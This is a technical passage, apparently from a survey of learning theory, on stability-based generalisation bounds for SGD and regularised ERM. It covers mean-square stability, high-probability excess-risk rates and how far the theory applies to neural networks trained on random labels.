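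The mistake has no practical consequence, since e⁻³⁷⁰ is negligible too. A second mistake is in the constant. Allowing √T extra draws gives a distance of 6Lη√T + 4LηT/n, while the theorem has 4 in both places. Allowing half as many extra draws gives the theorem's constants, and Bernstein's inequality then limits the failure probability for all pairs to about 10⁻²⁷ at T = n = 10,000. The theorem therefore holds with a different failure probability.

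For losses with kinks, a bound that holds with high probability over the random draws is only slightly larger than a bound on the average, because the term η√T is present for every seed. In the earlier example with 10,000 passes and η = 0.000001, the average distance is at most 0.06. With 99% confidence over the seed, the distance is at most 0.062 for all pairs.

### Treating the draws like data

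An older approach applies McDiarmid's inequality to the random draws. If changing one of the T draws changes the loss by at most ρ, then with probability at least 1 − θ the loss fluctuates over the seeds by at most about ρ√(T ln(1/θ)). Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil proved a bound of this type in 2005. London (2017) used the sensitivity to individual draws to extend Hardt and colleagues' results to bounds that hold with high probability over the seed. Feldman and Vondrák report that London's bound has an overhead of √T and requires independent draws at every step, which excludes shuffling.

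For smooth convex losses, one changed draw can move the parameters by 2Lη, so ρ = 0.02 in the running example with η = 0.01. After one pass, ρ√T is 2, which is too large to be useful for a loss between 0 and 1. The approach works much better for strongly convex losses, the case London concentrated on. In the toy problem with step size 1/t, SGD returns the average of the examples it has drawn. One changed draw moves that average by at most 1/T, so ρ√T is 0.01.

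McDiarmid's inequality gives such a loose bound because it allows for a change in any of the T draws. The count N gives a sharper one because two neighbouring runs use different data only when they draw the one example that differs between their datasets.

### Mean-square stability

Requiring stability for all pairs at once is a problem when the step sizes decrease. Suppose the step size is η = 1/√t at step t and the loss is smooth enough to allow this. The first example SGD draws can move the parameters by up to 1, so replacing that example can move the result by 2. Some example is drawn first under every seed, so the distance bound for all pairs is never below 2, although the average distance after one pass is at most 0.04.

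Yuan and Li, in *L2-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (2023), proposed a condition between the average and the worst seed. An algorithm has mean-square stability γ₂ if, for all neighbouring samples S and S′ and every example z,

E[ (ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z))² ] ≤ γ₂²,

where the average is over the seed and both runs use the same one. Squaring prevents positive and negative changes from cancelling and gives rare large changes more weight. The algorithm that memorises on 1% of seeds has γ₂ = √0.01 = 0.1, ten times its average stability.

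For SGD on smooth convex losses, the second moment of N gives γ₂ directly. Since E N² ≤ m + m²,

γ₂ ≤ 2L²η √(m + m²),

which is 0.028 for one pass with η = 0.01. Yuan and Li's formula has an additional factor of √10 and also covers varying step sizes. The same calculation for η = 1/√t gives 0.074, so the first draw no longer ruins the bound. For losses with kinks, their γ₂ is of order η√T + ηT/n, the same as the average distance.

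For non-convex losses, where the step size has to fall like 1/t, mean-square stability is considerably worse than average stability. SGD draws the replaced example at the first step with probability 1/n, and that step has length of order 1, so γ₂ is of order 1/√n even if later steps do not magnify the difference. Average stability can still be close to order 1/n because, as with the memorising seed, the large difference occurs only for rare random choices.

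Yuan and Li's main theorem bounds the average absolute gap. With confidence 1 − δ over the sample and up to constants,

E|gap| ≤ γ₂ ln n ln(1/δ) + M √(ln(1/δ)/n),

where the average is over the seed. This excludes the coin-flip algorithm, whose gaps of 1 and −1 cancel in an ordinary average. It still leaves room for a bad seed, because Markov's inequality gives only a factor of 1/θ for a single run.

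### Boosting the confidence with several runs

Yuan and Li remove the factor 1/θ by training several times, an instance of confidence boosting, an idea that they trace to Schapire (1990). The procedure has three steps:

1. Set aside part of the sample, for example 1,000 of the 10,000 examples.
2. Run the algorithm on the rest with K independent seeds, where K ≥ 2 ln(2/δ). For δ = 0.01, this means 11 runs.
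3. Choose the run whose training loss is closest to its loss on the held-out examples.

By Markov's inequality, each run has a gap of at most twice the average with probability at least ½, so the probability that all 11 runs exceed twice the average is at most 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005. We can then use the held-out examples to choose a run that is almost as good as the best one. For the chosen model, the bound above holds with confidence 1 − δ over the sample and all the seeds, with γ₂ for the smaller training set. The sampling term grows by a factor of 1/√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the held-out share of the data, and ln(K/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). The factor is 3.3 for μ = 0.1 and 10 for μ = 0.01.

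The selection rule is based on a small gap rather than a low loss, so it may well choose a run that learned nothing. For excess risk, Yuan and Li therefore choose the run with the lowest held-out loss. A more basic objection is that the held-out examples already measure the population risk, without any stability assumption. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 of them estimate it to within 0.062 for all 11 runs at 99% confidence. The theorem adds a guarantee, before any training, that at least one run will have a small gap. The procedure also doesn't help someone who can do only one large run.

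### The root mean square gap and single runs

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen strengthened the bound for the original algorithm, without repeated runs. They treat the loss as a function of the seed and regard this whole function as one vector, whose length is its root mean square over the seeds. Mean-square stability is then ordinary uniform stability for vectors, which their concentration theorem covers. With confidence 1 − δ over the sample, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen obtain

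√(E gap²) ≤ 84γ₂ ln(e²/δ) + 2 √(V̄ ln(e²/δ)/n) + 4M ln(e²/δ)/n,

where V̄ is the variance of the loss over fresh examples, averaged over the seeds. The factor ln n has gone, and the left-hand side is never smaller than Yuan and Li's average absolute gap. With γ₂ = 0.028 and the published constants, the first term alone is about 16, so the bound is useful only for much larger samples or much smaller steps.

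Chebyshev's inequality turns the root mean square into a bound for a single run that is larger by a factor of 1/√θ. Mean-square stability alone cannot give a better bound. The memorising algorithm has a root mean square gap of 0.1, so the inequality bounds the probability of a gap of 1 by 0.01, which is its exact probability.

For SGD, the same paper's bound for deterministic algorithms can avoid this loss, because it depends only on the root mean square of the training examples' separate constants γⱼ. Once the seed is fixed, γⱼ = 2L²ηNⱼ for smooth convex losses, where Nⱼ is the number of times SGD draws example j. The squares of these counts add up to T + 2C, where C is the number of pairs of steps at which SGD draws the same example. Any two steps draw the same example with probability 1/n, so after one pass the average of the Nⱼ² is about 2, with a standard deviation of only 0.014 over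 the seeds. The root mean square of the γⱼ is therefore about 0.028 for almost every seed, although the most frequently drawn example has a γⱼ of 0.12 or more. The union bound treats all the other examples as if they were as influential as that one.

The mean-square argument with Chebyshev's inequality again gives the best number at this sample size. Adapted to separate constants, it has the form

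|gap| ≤ 2 · (average γⱼ) + √((4 · (average γⱼ²) + M²/n)/δ).

For one pass of SGD with η = 0.01 that samples the data with replacement, the average γⱼ is 0.02 for every seed, and the average γⱼ² over the seeds is 0.0008. The gap is therefore at most 0.61 with 99% confidence over the sample and the seed together. If SGD shuffles the data instead, every γⱼ is 0.02, and the bound is 0.45.

The last table compares the conditions. The stability values are for one pass of SGD on a smooth convex loss with n = 10,000, η = 0.01 and L = 1. Values for "most seeds" hold for at least 99% of seeds.

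| Condition | Stability value | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Small change in loss, averaged over seeds | 0.02 | the average gap over seeds, for most samples |
| Small mean-square change in loss | 0.028 | the root mean square gap over seeds, for most samples; a factor 1/√θ for one run |
| Small mean-square change, several runs and held-out data | 0.028 for each run, slightly more on the smaller training set | the gap of the chosen run |
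| Small distance for each pair separately, for most seeds | 0.08 | not enough for a single run |
| Small distance for all pairs at once, for most seeds | 0.18 | the gap of a single run, with probability 1 − δ − θ |
| Small root mean square of the γⱼ, for most seeds | 0.03 | the gap of a single run, with probability 1 − δ − θ |
| Small distance for every seed, by fixed order or shuffling | 0.02 | the gap of a single run, with probability 1 − δ |

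## How fast can excess risk fall with high probability?

Feldman and Vondrák split the excess risk, measured against the best parameters w* in the allowed set, into three parts:

R(A(S)) − R(w*) = [R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] + [R̂(A(S)) − min R̂] + [min R̂ − R(w*)].

The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The middle one is the optimisation error, the amount by which the final training loss exceeds the lowest possible training loss. The last bracket does not depend on the algorithm. Since min R̂ is at most R̂(w*), and w* does not depend on the sample, this bracket is at most 0 on average and at most M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with confidence 1 − δ. In the running example, the latter bound is 0.015.

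### Trading training error against stability

Longer training or weaker regularisation lowers the optimisation error and raises the generalisation gap. For full-batch gradient descent on smooth convex losses, with L = 1, parameters in the unit ball and steps of at most 1/β, the optimisation error is at most 2/(ηT) and the stability parameter is at most 2ηT/n. With n = 10,000, the average excess risk is therefore at most 2/(ηT) + ηT/5,000.

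| Sum of step sizes ηT | Optimisation error | Stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.202 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.202 |

The best choice is ηT = √n, which gives a bound of 4/√n. For regularised ERM with n = 10,000 and λ = 2/√n = 0.02, the penalty adds at most 0.01 and the stability parameter is at most 0.01, so the average excess risk is at most 0.02. Both bounds have the best possible order, 1/√n.

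A bound that holds with high probability has a larger stability term, so it needs stronger regularisation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that regularised ERM with λ of order 1/√n has the optimal average excess risk, and they conjectured that a high-probability version holds. The table gives the best λ for each general bound on the gap, leaving out constants and the dependence on δ.

| Bound on the gap | Stability term | Best λ | Excess risk | Extra data needed to halve it |
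|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | γ√n | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| 2018 | √γ | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 2019 | γ ln² n | ln n/√n | ln n/√n | 5 to 6 times at n = 10,000 |
| 2026 | γ | 1/√n | 1/√n | 4 times |

The 2019 bound settled the conjecture up to logarithmic factors. Feldman and Vondrák proved that, with λ = ln n/√n, the excess risk of regularised ERM is at most c ln(n/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ, for a constant c. They obtained the same rate for gradient descent on smooth losses with about β√n/ln n steps of size 1/β. The 2026 bound, with λ of order √(ln(1/δ)/n), gives an excess risk of order √(ln(1/δ)/n) for regularised ERM. Regularised ERM therefore needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples to reach accuracy ε, as does the best possible algorithm.

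At n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality still gives the smallest proved general bound on the gap, 0.24. Adding 0.01 for the penalty and 0.015 for the last bracket gives an excess risk of at most 0.27 with 98% confidence.

### Losses with kinks

For SGD on convex losses with kinks, the distance bound of Bassily and colleagues gives a stability parameter of 2η√T + 4ηT/n when L = 1. The training error of the averaged parameters is at most 1/(2ηT) + η/2 on average over the seeds. After one pass over 10,000 examples, the sum of these two bounds is about 0.20 at the η that minimises it. With T = n² steps, which is 10,000 passes, the best η is about 0.0000003 and the sum is 0.035, or 3.5/√n. The random draws add little over that many steps, so the 1/√n rate also holds with high probability, up to logarithmic factors.

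For a single pass, Nemirovski and Yudin's argument, which does not use stability, gives an average excess risk of 0.01 with η = 0.01. Feldman and Vondrák also point out that one can smooth the loss before training. The Moreau envelope turns a convex 1-Lipschitz loss into a σ-smooth one that differs from it by at most 1/(2σ). With σ = √n = 100 the difference is at most 0.005, which is below the target rate. A single pass of SGD on the smoothed losses then has an excess risk of order 1/√n up to logarithms, with high probability over both the sample and the seed. Each gradient of the smoothed loss requires solving a small minimisation problem, though for simple losses such as the hinge loss there is a formula for the solution.

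### Why strong convexity should help

Suppose the losses are λ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz, and the algorithm is exact ERM. Its optimisation error is 0 and the last bracket is at most 0 on average, so the average excess risk is at most γ ≤ 2L²/(λn). For λ = L = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.0002, compared with 1/√n = 0.01. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a bound of this order in 2009 and asked whether the rate 1/n also holds with high probability. Markov's inequality gives only 2L²/(λnδ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

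Bounding the three brackets separately cannot give a rate faster than 1/√n, because the gap and the last bracket each contain a sampling error of that order, however stable the algorithm is. But the two errors have opposite signs, and both come from using the training loss on the same examples to estimate risk, one at the learned parameters and the other at w*. If the learned parameters are close to w*, the errors nearly cancel.

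In the toy problem with n = 10,000 examples drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the training loss of the best guess, ½, has a standard deviation of 0.00037. The average excess risk of ERM is 0.0000042, about ninety times smaller.

The usual alternatives to stability did not help with ERM. Algorithms that process the examples one at a time already had high-probability bounds because their errors form a martingale, but ERM uses all the examples at once. Uniform convergence also fails, even when restricted to a small neighbourhood of the optimum, as Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy note. Their paper *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* answered the 2009 question up to a factor of ln n.

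### The generalised Bernstein condition

Their proof needs the loss of a nearly optimal model to resemble the loss of an optimal one on most examples. The generalised Bernstein condition, which they take from Koltchinskii, expresses this with a constant B. For every w in the allowed set there must be a minimiser w* of the population risk with

E (ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w*, z))² ≤ B (R(w) − R(w*)).

Strongly convex Lipschitz losses satisfy the Bernstein condition E[(ℓ(w; z) − ℓ(w*; z))²] ≤ B(R(w) − R(w*)). The left-hand side is at most L²‖w − w*‖² because the loss is L-Lipschitz, and λ-strong convexity gives R(w) − R(w*) ≥ (λ/2)‖w − w*‖², so the condition holds with B = 2L²/λ.

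The loss zw, with w between −1 and 1 and z = ±1, shows how B can grow. Let z be 1 with probability ½ + b for a small bias b > 0. The population risk is 2bw, so w* = −1 and the excess risk is 2b(w + 1). The left-hand side of the condition is (w + 1)², which is at most 1/b times the excess risk, so B = 1/b. With b = 0.01 and n = 10,000, B/n is 0.01, the same as 1/√n, so the condition gives no faster rate. If b = 0, every w has the same risk, and the condition holds with B = 0 because w* may depend on w and can be set equal to it. An older version of the condition, which uses one fixed w*, would fail in this case.

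### From the condition to the rate 1/n

Let f̄(z) be the loss on z averaged over all the training samples that the algorithm might have received, and let e be the average excess risk. The proof, slightly simplified, runs as follows for exact ERM:

1. The 2020 concentration inequality splits the gap into a stability part of order γ ln n ln(1/δ) and the sampling error of f̄, which is E f̄(z) minus the average of f̄(zᵢ). Because f̄ does not depend on the sample, its sampling error is an ordinary average of independent terms.
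2. In the last bracket, replace min R̂ by R̂(w*), which is at least as large. The bracket becomes the sampling error of ℓ(w*, z) with the opposite sign, and the two errors merge into the sampling error of one fixed function, f̄(z) − ℓ(w*, z).
3. The mean square of an average is at most the average of the mean squares. By the Bernstein condition, the variance of this function is therefore at most Be.
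4. Bernstein's inequality bounds the merged error by order √(Be ln(1/δ)/n) + M ln(1/δ)/n.
5. For ERM, e is at most γ. The square root of γ · B/n is at most the larger of γ and B/n, so it adds nothing of a higher order.

If the risk has several minimisers, the proof uses the one that the condition assigns to an independent training run and averages over those runs. The result is

excess risk ≤ c (γ ln n + (M + B)/n) ln(1/δ)

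with confidence 1 − δ, where c is a constant.

For strongly convex losses, γ and B/n are both 2L²/(λn). The cap M is also unnecessary, because if a loss is both L-Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex on the allowed set, every allowed w lies within 2L/λ of w*. The losses of w and w* then differ by at most 2L²/λ. This gives an excess risk of order L² ln n ln(1/δ)/(λn).

With λ = L = 1 and n = 10,000, the quantity √(Bγ/n) from the fourth step is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for the sampling term in the general bound. With λ = 0.02, as in the running example, it is also 0.01, so there is no improvement. The faster rate helps only when the curvature λ is well above 1/√n.

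### Removing ln n

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the ln n factor in 2026, which fully answers the 2009 question. The excess risk of ERM is of order L² ln(1/δ)/(λn) in any dimension, without any smoothness assumption. This follows from using their concentration theorem in the proof above. They also found a second proof, which does not require ERM to be stable.

The second proof assumes that on every sample the empirical risk rises at least as fast as (λ/2) times the squared distance from its nearest minimiser. Strong convexity implies this, but the weaker condition also allows many minimisers, and an algorithm that jumps between them need not be stable. The proof studies the lowest training loss, m(S) = min R̂, which is the same for all of them:

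1. Let w be any minimiser on S, and let Sⁱ be the sample with a fresh example z′ in place of zᵢ. The nearest minimiser on Sⁱ is within 4L/(λn) of w, and w comes within 8L²/(λn²) of the lowest training loss on Sⁱ.
2. The training loss of w on Sⁱ is m(S) + [ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w, zᵢ)]/n. Averaging over z′ and adding up over all i gives R(w) = m(S) + Σᵢ E[m(Sⁱ) − m(S)], with an error of at most 8L²/(λn). The function m therefore determines the population risk of every minimiser up to this error.
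3. Split m into pieces, one for each subset of the examples, as in the proof of the concentration theorem. The sum over i multiplies the piece for a subset of k examples by −k. Adding m(S) itself changes this to 1 − k, which is 0 for k = 1. The pieces for single examples, which carry the ordinary sampling error, drop out exactly.
4. The constant piece is the average of m(S), which is at most R(w*). The pieces for two or more examples measure how the effect of replacing one example depends on another. That interaction is of order L²/(λn²) for each pair, and the concentration theorem bounds the total by order L² ln(1/δ)/(λn).

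With the proved constants, every algorithm with optimisation error Δ satisfies, with confidence 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ 1310 L² ln(e²/δ)/(λn) + L √(2Δ/λ).

For λ = L = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the first term is 0.87. Markov's inequality gives a bound of 0.02, and it remains tighter until δ falls to about one in 7,000. In the toy problem, the excess risk is below 0.00009 on 99% of samples.

When the loss has kinks, the term L√(2Δ/λ) makes training slow, because Δ must be of order 1/n² to preserve the rate 1/n. Full-batch subgradient descent with step sizes 2/(λ(t + 1)) reaches Δ ≤ 2L²/(λ(T + 1)), so it needs about n² steps. The general argument isn't needed for smooth losses, since gradient descent is stable after any number of steps and its optimisation error shrinks geometrically. With β = L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, gradient descent takes about 115 steps to bring the error down to 1/(λn)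 = 0.001, ignoring a constant, while the subgradient method would take about 100 million.

### When 1/n² is possible

For smooth losses there is a route through gradients. The population risk satisfies gradient domination, also called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, if

R(w) − R(w*) ≤ ‖∇R(w)‖²/(2μ)

for some μ > 0. Strong convexity implies it, and some non-convex functions satisfy it too. If training brings the empirical gradient to zero, the population gradient at the learned parameters equals the gradient gap, for which high-probability bounds exist. Squaring such a bound gives an excess risk of order

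(1/μ) [ V ln(1/δ)/n + (ε² + L²/n²) ln²(1/δ) ],

where ε is the stability of the gradients and V their variance over fresh examples. If ε is of order 1/n, everything except the term with V is of order 1/n².

Zhu and colleagues used this route, with an additional factor of ln² n on ε², to obtain the first dimension-free rates of order 1/n² from stability. Earlier results of that order by Xu and Zeevi relied on uniform convergence and required n to be at least of order d. Zhu and colleagues control V with the inequality ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2βℓ, which Lei and Ying's bounds also rely on. V is then small enough if the population risk at the optimum, R(w*), is of order 1/n.

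Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the ln² n and replaced R(w*) with a bound on the variance of the gradients. For smooth convex losses, a variance of order 1/n at w* is enough, provided n is large compared with β/μ. This is a weaker requirement than a small R(w*). For example, adding 5 to every loss raises R(w*) by 5 but doesn't change the gradients.

Some such low-noise condition is necessary. Let z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be ½(w − z)². This problem is smooth and strongly convex, ERM solves it exactly, and replacing one example changes the gradients by at most 2/n. The excess risk is half the square of the sample average, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that this risk is at least 1/(4n) with probability at least 1/12. For n = 10,000 that bound is 0.000025, whereas 1/n² is 0.00000001. The variance of the gradient at the optimum is 1 here, so no rate faster than 1/n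 is possible with high probability.

If z is instead 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, the gradient variance at w* is about 1/n and the average excess risk is about 1/(2n²). In this example the problem gets easier as n grows. For a single fixed problem, the condition means that the gradient at w* is the same on essentially every example.

### A theorem that needed repair

The published version of Zhu and colleagues' paper also contains a theorem for ERM that assumes gradient domination for both the empirical and the population risk, without strong convexity. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen disproved it as stated. The theorem's proof treats the minimiser of the empirical risk as unique, but gradient domination controls only the distance to the set of minimisers, and ERM may choose very different members of that set on neighbouring samples. In one of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's examples, the gradients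 change by 2 − 1/n, while the proof needs a change of at most 100/n.

Their other example refutes the theorem's conclusion. There are 2n equally likely examples, numbered j = 1, …, 2n, and the parameters are u between 0 and 1 and v₁, …, v₂ₙ between −1 and 1. The loss on example j is

1 − u + (1 − vⱼ)²/4.

The slope in u is −1 everywhere, so the squared gradient is always at least 1. Since the excess risk never exceeds 2, gradient domination holds with μ = ¼ for all values of the vⱼ. The training loss is 0 when u = 1, vⱼ = 1 for the examples in the sample and vⱼ = −1 for all others. But the loss is then 1 on every example outside the sample, and at least half of all examples are outside it. The excess risk is therefore at least ½ on every sample, while the theorem's bound tends to 0.

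This example relies on the minimum lying on the boundary of the allowed set, where the gradient need not vanish. It does not rule out a version of the theorem without constraints, but that version would need a proof that the chosen minimiser has stable gradients.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved a replacement that does not use stability. Suppose that the losses are β-smooth and never negative, that w is unconstrained, that the empirical risk satisfies gradient domination with constant μ, and that n ≥ 4β/μ. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, every minimiser of the empirical risk has excess risk at most

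14βv* ln(6/δ)/(μ²n) + 10βG² ln²(6/δ)/(μ²n²),

where v* is the variance of the gradient at w* and G is its largest length there. The proof finds an empirical minimiser near w*, compares the population risks of all the empirical minimisers, and needs concentration only for the gradients at the fixed point w*. For the coin flips with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.009, while the route through gradient stability gives 0.10. The excess risk on 99% of samples is below about 0.0004.

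## How much do stability bounds say about the models people train?

Stability bounds guarantee very little for a neural network trained for many epochs to near-zero training error. Experiments on a standard image benchmark show that the uniform stability parameter γ must be about 0.9 for such training, which makes every bound based on uniform stability useless. Data-dependent notions of stability avoid this problem, but most bound only the average generalisation gap and are hard to establish for long training runs.

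### The assumptions in practice

People train most classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. This loss has no cap M, since the probability can be arbitrarily close to 0. This is a minor problem, because argument stability also applies to a second, bounded loss used only for evaluation.

The constants L and β are a bigger problem. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, estimated them for a network with 18,000 parameters by recording the largest gradient and the largest curvature while it trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their estimates were L ≈ 79 and β ≈ 1,692, and the true constants are at least this large. With this β and a constant step size of 0.01, the proof allows a single step on a shared example to multiply the distance between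 two runs by about 18.

Steps of c/t keep the non-convex distance bound under control. For c = 0.001, n = 10,000 and these values of L and β, the bound of Hardt and colleagues is 0.13 after one pass and reaches 1 after about 25. But steps this short hardly train the network. They add up to 0.01 in one pass, so the parameter vector moves by at most 0.8, which is about 0.006 for a typical one of its 18,000 parameters.

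Ma and colleagues note that people rarely use steps of order 1/t because training becomes too slow, and they list three ways in which others have tried to avoid them:

- Adding random noise to every update makes stability easier to prove, but the results are hard to carry over to ordinary SGD.
- Gradient domination allows longer steps, but it is a restrictive assumption closely related to convexity.
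- Bounding the gradient gap instead of the gap in loss also allows longer steps, but these results typically do not cover several passes.

The theorem for homogeneous networks assumes that the training loss never falls below half the lowest attainable population risk, so it does not cover networks that fit noisy data perfectly.

Batch size matters too. The proof for non-convex losses relies on SGD taking many steps before it picks the replaced example. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example from the first step, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable form of stability for it on non-convex losses.

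### Comparing two training runs

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues measured how far two runs drift apart for four networks, which are small by today's standards.

| Data | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | batches of 60; best test error after about five passes |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | three convolutional layers | constant steps, no regularisation; test error below 20% |
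| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | AlexNet | weight decay, dropout and altered copies of the images |
| Penn Treebank, English text | recurrent network with two layers of 200 units | 929,000 training words, batches of 20 |

They removed a random example from the training set to make one sample, then replaced a random example in that sample with the removed one to make a second. They trained on both samples with the same seed and recorded the Euclidean distance between corresponding layers every 100 updates.

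The distance between the runs grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. Halving the step size typically halved the generalisation gap, and step size affected the gap considerably more than network size did. On ImageNet, the runs drifted apart much faster when SGD processed the replaced example at the start of each pass rather than at the end, as the proof for non-convex losses suggests.

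The distance and the gap tended to rise together, but both grow with training time, which weakens this as evidence for the theory. The distance also depends on how the network is parameterised, so its absolute size means little. An experiment on one pair of samples can only give a lower bound on α, because α is the largest distance over all pairs.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) raised the best-known objection to uniform stability in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Hardt and Recht co-wrote both this paper and the 2016 stability paper. The team trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random. Random labels bear no relation to the images, so no model can be right on more than about 10% of new images.

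The networks fitted the random labels with the same step sizes, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The table gives the gap between training and test accuracy for networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation.

| Network | Parameters | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 0.24 | 0.90 |
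| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 0.49 | 0.89 |

On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks generally still fitted random labels with weight decay on, although the small AlexNet failed to.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that uniform stability cannot explain the small gap on true labels, because it is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels. The average gap is at most γ for every data distribution, including one with random labels. The small Inception network has a gap of 0.90 on random labels, so their result implies that γ for this training procedure is at least about 0.90. The same γ applies when the labels are correct. More data would not help, because the networks would still fail on new examples with random labels.

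The argument applies only to training that goes on long enough for the network to memorise its training data. Zhang and colleagues report that the network starts to fit random labels only after several passes over the data. Their results are consistent with a small γ for a shorter run, and the theorem of Hardt and colleagues gives a small γ only for a few passes.

Uniform convergence runs into the same difficulty, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates. If the networks could in effect represent only simple functions, they would have a high training error on random labels, but they do not.

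### Stability that depends on the data

The natural response is to average over the data instead of taking the worst case. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) presents three versions. The last column shows what each would give for the small Inception network on true labels.

| Notion | Average over | Worst case over | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | nothing | samples, replacements and test examples | at least 0.90 |
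| Data-dependent uniform stability | samples | replacements and test examples | close to 1 |
| On-average stability | samples, replacements and test examples | nothing | 0.14 |

Averaging over samples alone does not help. Suppose the replacement and the test example are the same clear photograph of a cat, labelled "truck". A network trained on it fits the wrong label, as Zhang and colleagues found at every level of label noise, while a network trained without it almost always answers "cat". The loss on this example therefore changes by 1 on nearly every sample.

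On-average stability distinguishes training on true labels from training on random ones, but only because it equals the average generalisation gap. Measuring it therefore doesn't explain the gap. A useful theory has to bound it by a quantity we can determine without knowing the gap.

Kuzborskij and Lampert bound it for SGD by properties of the starting point. For smooth convex losses and steps of c/√t, their bound is, up to constants,

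√(c · (R(w₁) − R*)) · T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n,

where R(w₁) is the population risk at the start, R* is the lowest possible risk and σ² is the variance of the gradients. With c = 1 and T = n = 10,000, the two terms are 0.001 √(R(w₁) − R*) and 0.01σ. The worst-case bound is of order 0.01 on the same scale, so the improvement is large only if the gradients have little noise.

For non-convex losses and steps of c/t, the bound replaces β in the formula of Hardt and colleagues with a quantity that depends on the average curvature at the starting point, and multiplies T by the population risk after training. In the earlier example with β = 10 and c = 1, the worst-case bound after one pass was 0.51, while the new formula gives 0.013 if the average curvature is 1 and the final risk is 0.2. Training from a starting point in a flat region with low risk should therefore generalise better, and Kuzborskij and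 Lampert suggest choosing among several pre-trained models on this basis.

They compared the two formulas on the MNIST network and found theirs about ten times smaller. But they used c = 0.001, and the theorem requires both c ≤ 1/β, which is 0.0006 for their estimate of β, and c ≤ 1/(4(2β ln T)²), which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 1,000 steps. The experiment therefore compares a proved bound with a formula used outside the range of its proof. My example above with c = 1 has the same problem.

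The theorem also covers at most one pass over the data, but networks memorise random labels only in later passes. It therefore does not address the long training runs that prompted Zhang and colleagues' objection. Like other on-average stability bounds, it gives no guarantee at confidence 1 − δ.

Lei and Ying's later bounds cover several passes and use the training loss in place of L, but they need convexity. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) lists further results for momentum and clipped gradients, and describes non-convex training with very noisy gradients as largely unexplored.

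*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) bounds how much replacing one example changes a test prediction in a particular training run. The change comes from the replaced example's gradient at the start of training and from the resulting drift in how the other examples influence the prediction. Multiplying the bound by the loss's Lipschitz constant in the prediction gives a stability bound. Because the bound tracks predictions, weight movements that do not affect the test predictions add nothing to the contribution from the replaced example's gradient.

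### Models with zero training error

A model interpolates its training data when it fits the data exactly. Its training loss is then 0, so its generalisation gap equals its population risk. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random. Every classifier then has a population risk of at least 0.10, so an interpolating one has a gap of at least 0.10, and γ must be at least 0.10 however large n is.

Bousquet and colleagues suggest replacing the training loss with the leave-one-out estimate,

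R_loo = (1/n) [ℓ(A(S∖1), z₁) + … + ℓ(A(S∖n), zₙ)],

where S∖i is the sample without its i-th example. Memorising does not improve this estimate.

The rule that copies the label of the nearest training example shows the difference. With 10% of labels flipped at random, its training loss is 0. Away from the boundary between the classes, it is wrong on about 18% of new examples, because either the new label or the copied one may be flipped. The leave-one-out estimate is also about 0.18. With 10,000 training examples, removing one changes the prediction on a new input with probability about 0.00002. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for hypothesis stability then places the population risk within about 0.1 of the leave-one-out estimate at 99% confidence, up to constants.

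The sharper bounds are harder to extend to this estimate. Bousquet and colleagues point out that the definition of uniform stability would have to exclude test examples that are in the training set. That would still not be enough for the nearest-neighbour rule, because removing a training example can change the loss by 1 on inputs right next to it. They say that proving useful stability for realistic interpolating algorithms, or extending their bounds to hypothesis stability, would need more work.

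*The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) analyses the difference between the leave-one-out estimate and the training loss. If the algorithm has stability ε and the loss is at most B in absolute value, replacing one example changes this difference by at most 2ε + 4B/n. McDiarmid's inequality then bounds how far the difference can be from its mean. For n = 10,000, B = 1 and failure probability δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.10 if ε = 0.0001 but 3.3 if ε = 0.01, because it multiplies ε by √n, as the 2002 bound does.

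*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which the smallest-norm network that fits the data exactly is stable, then applies the 2020 high-probability bound to the ordinary gap. Such conditions must exclude random label noise, by the argument above. Applying the result to a trained network would also require showing that training finds the smallest-norm solution.

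The practical obstacle to the leave-one-out estimate is its cost. For 10,000 examples, it takes 10,000 training runs.

### Testing stability from outside

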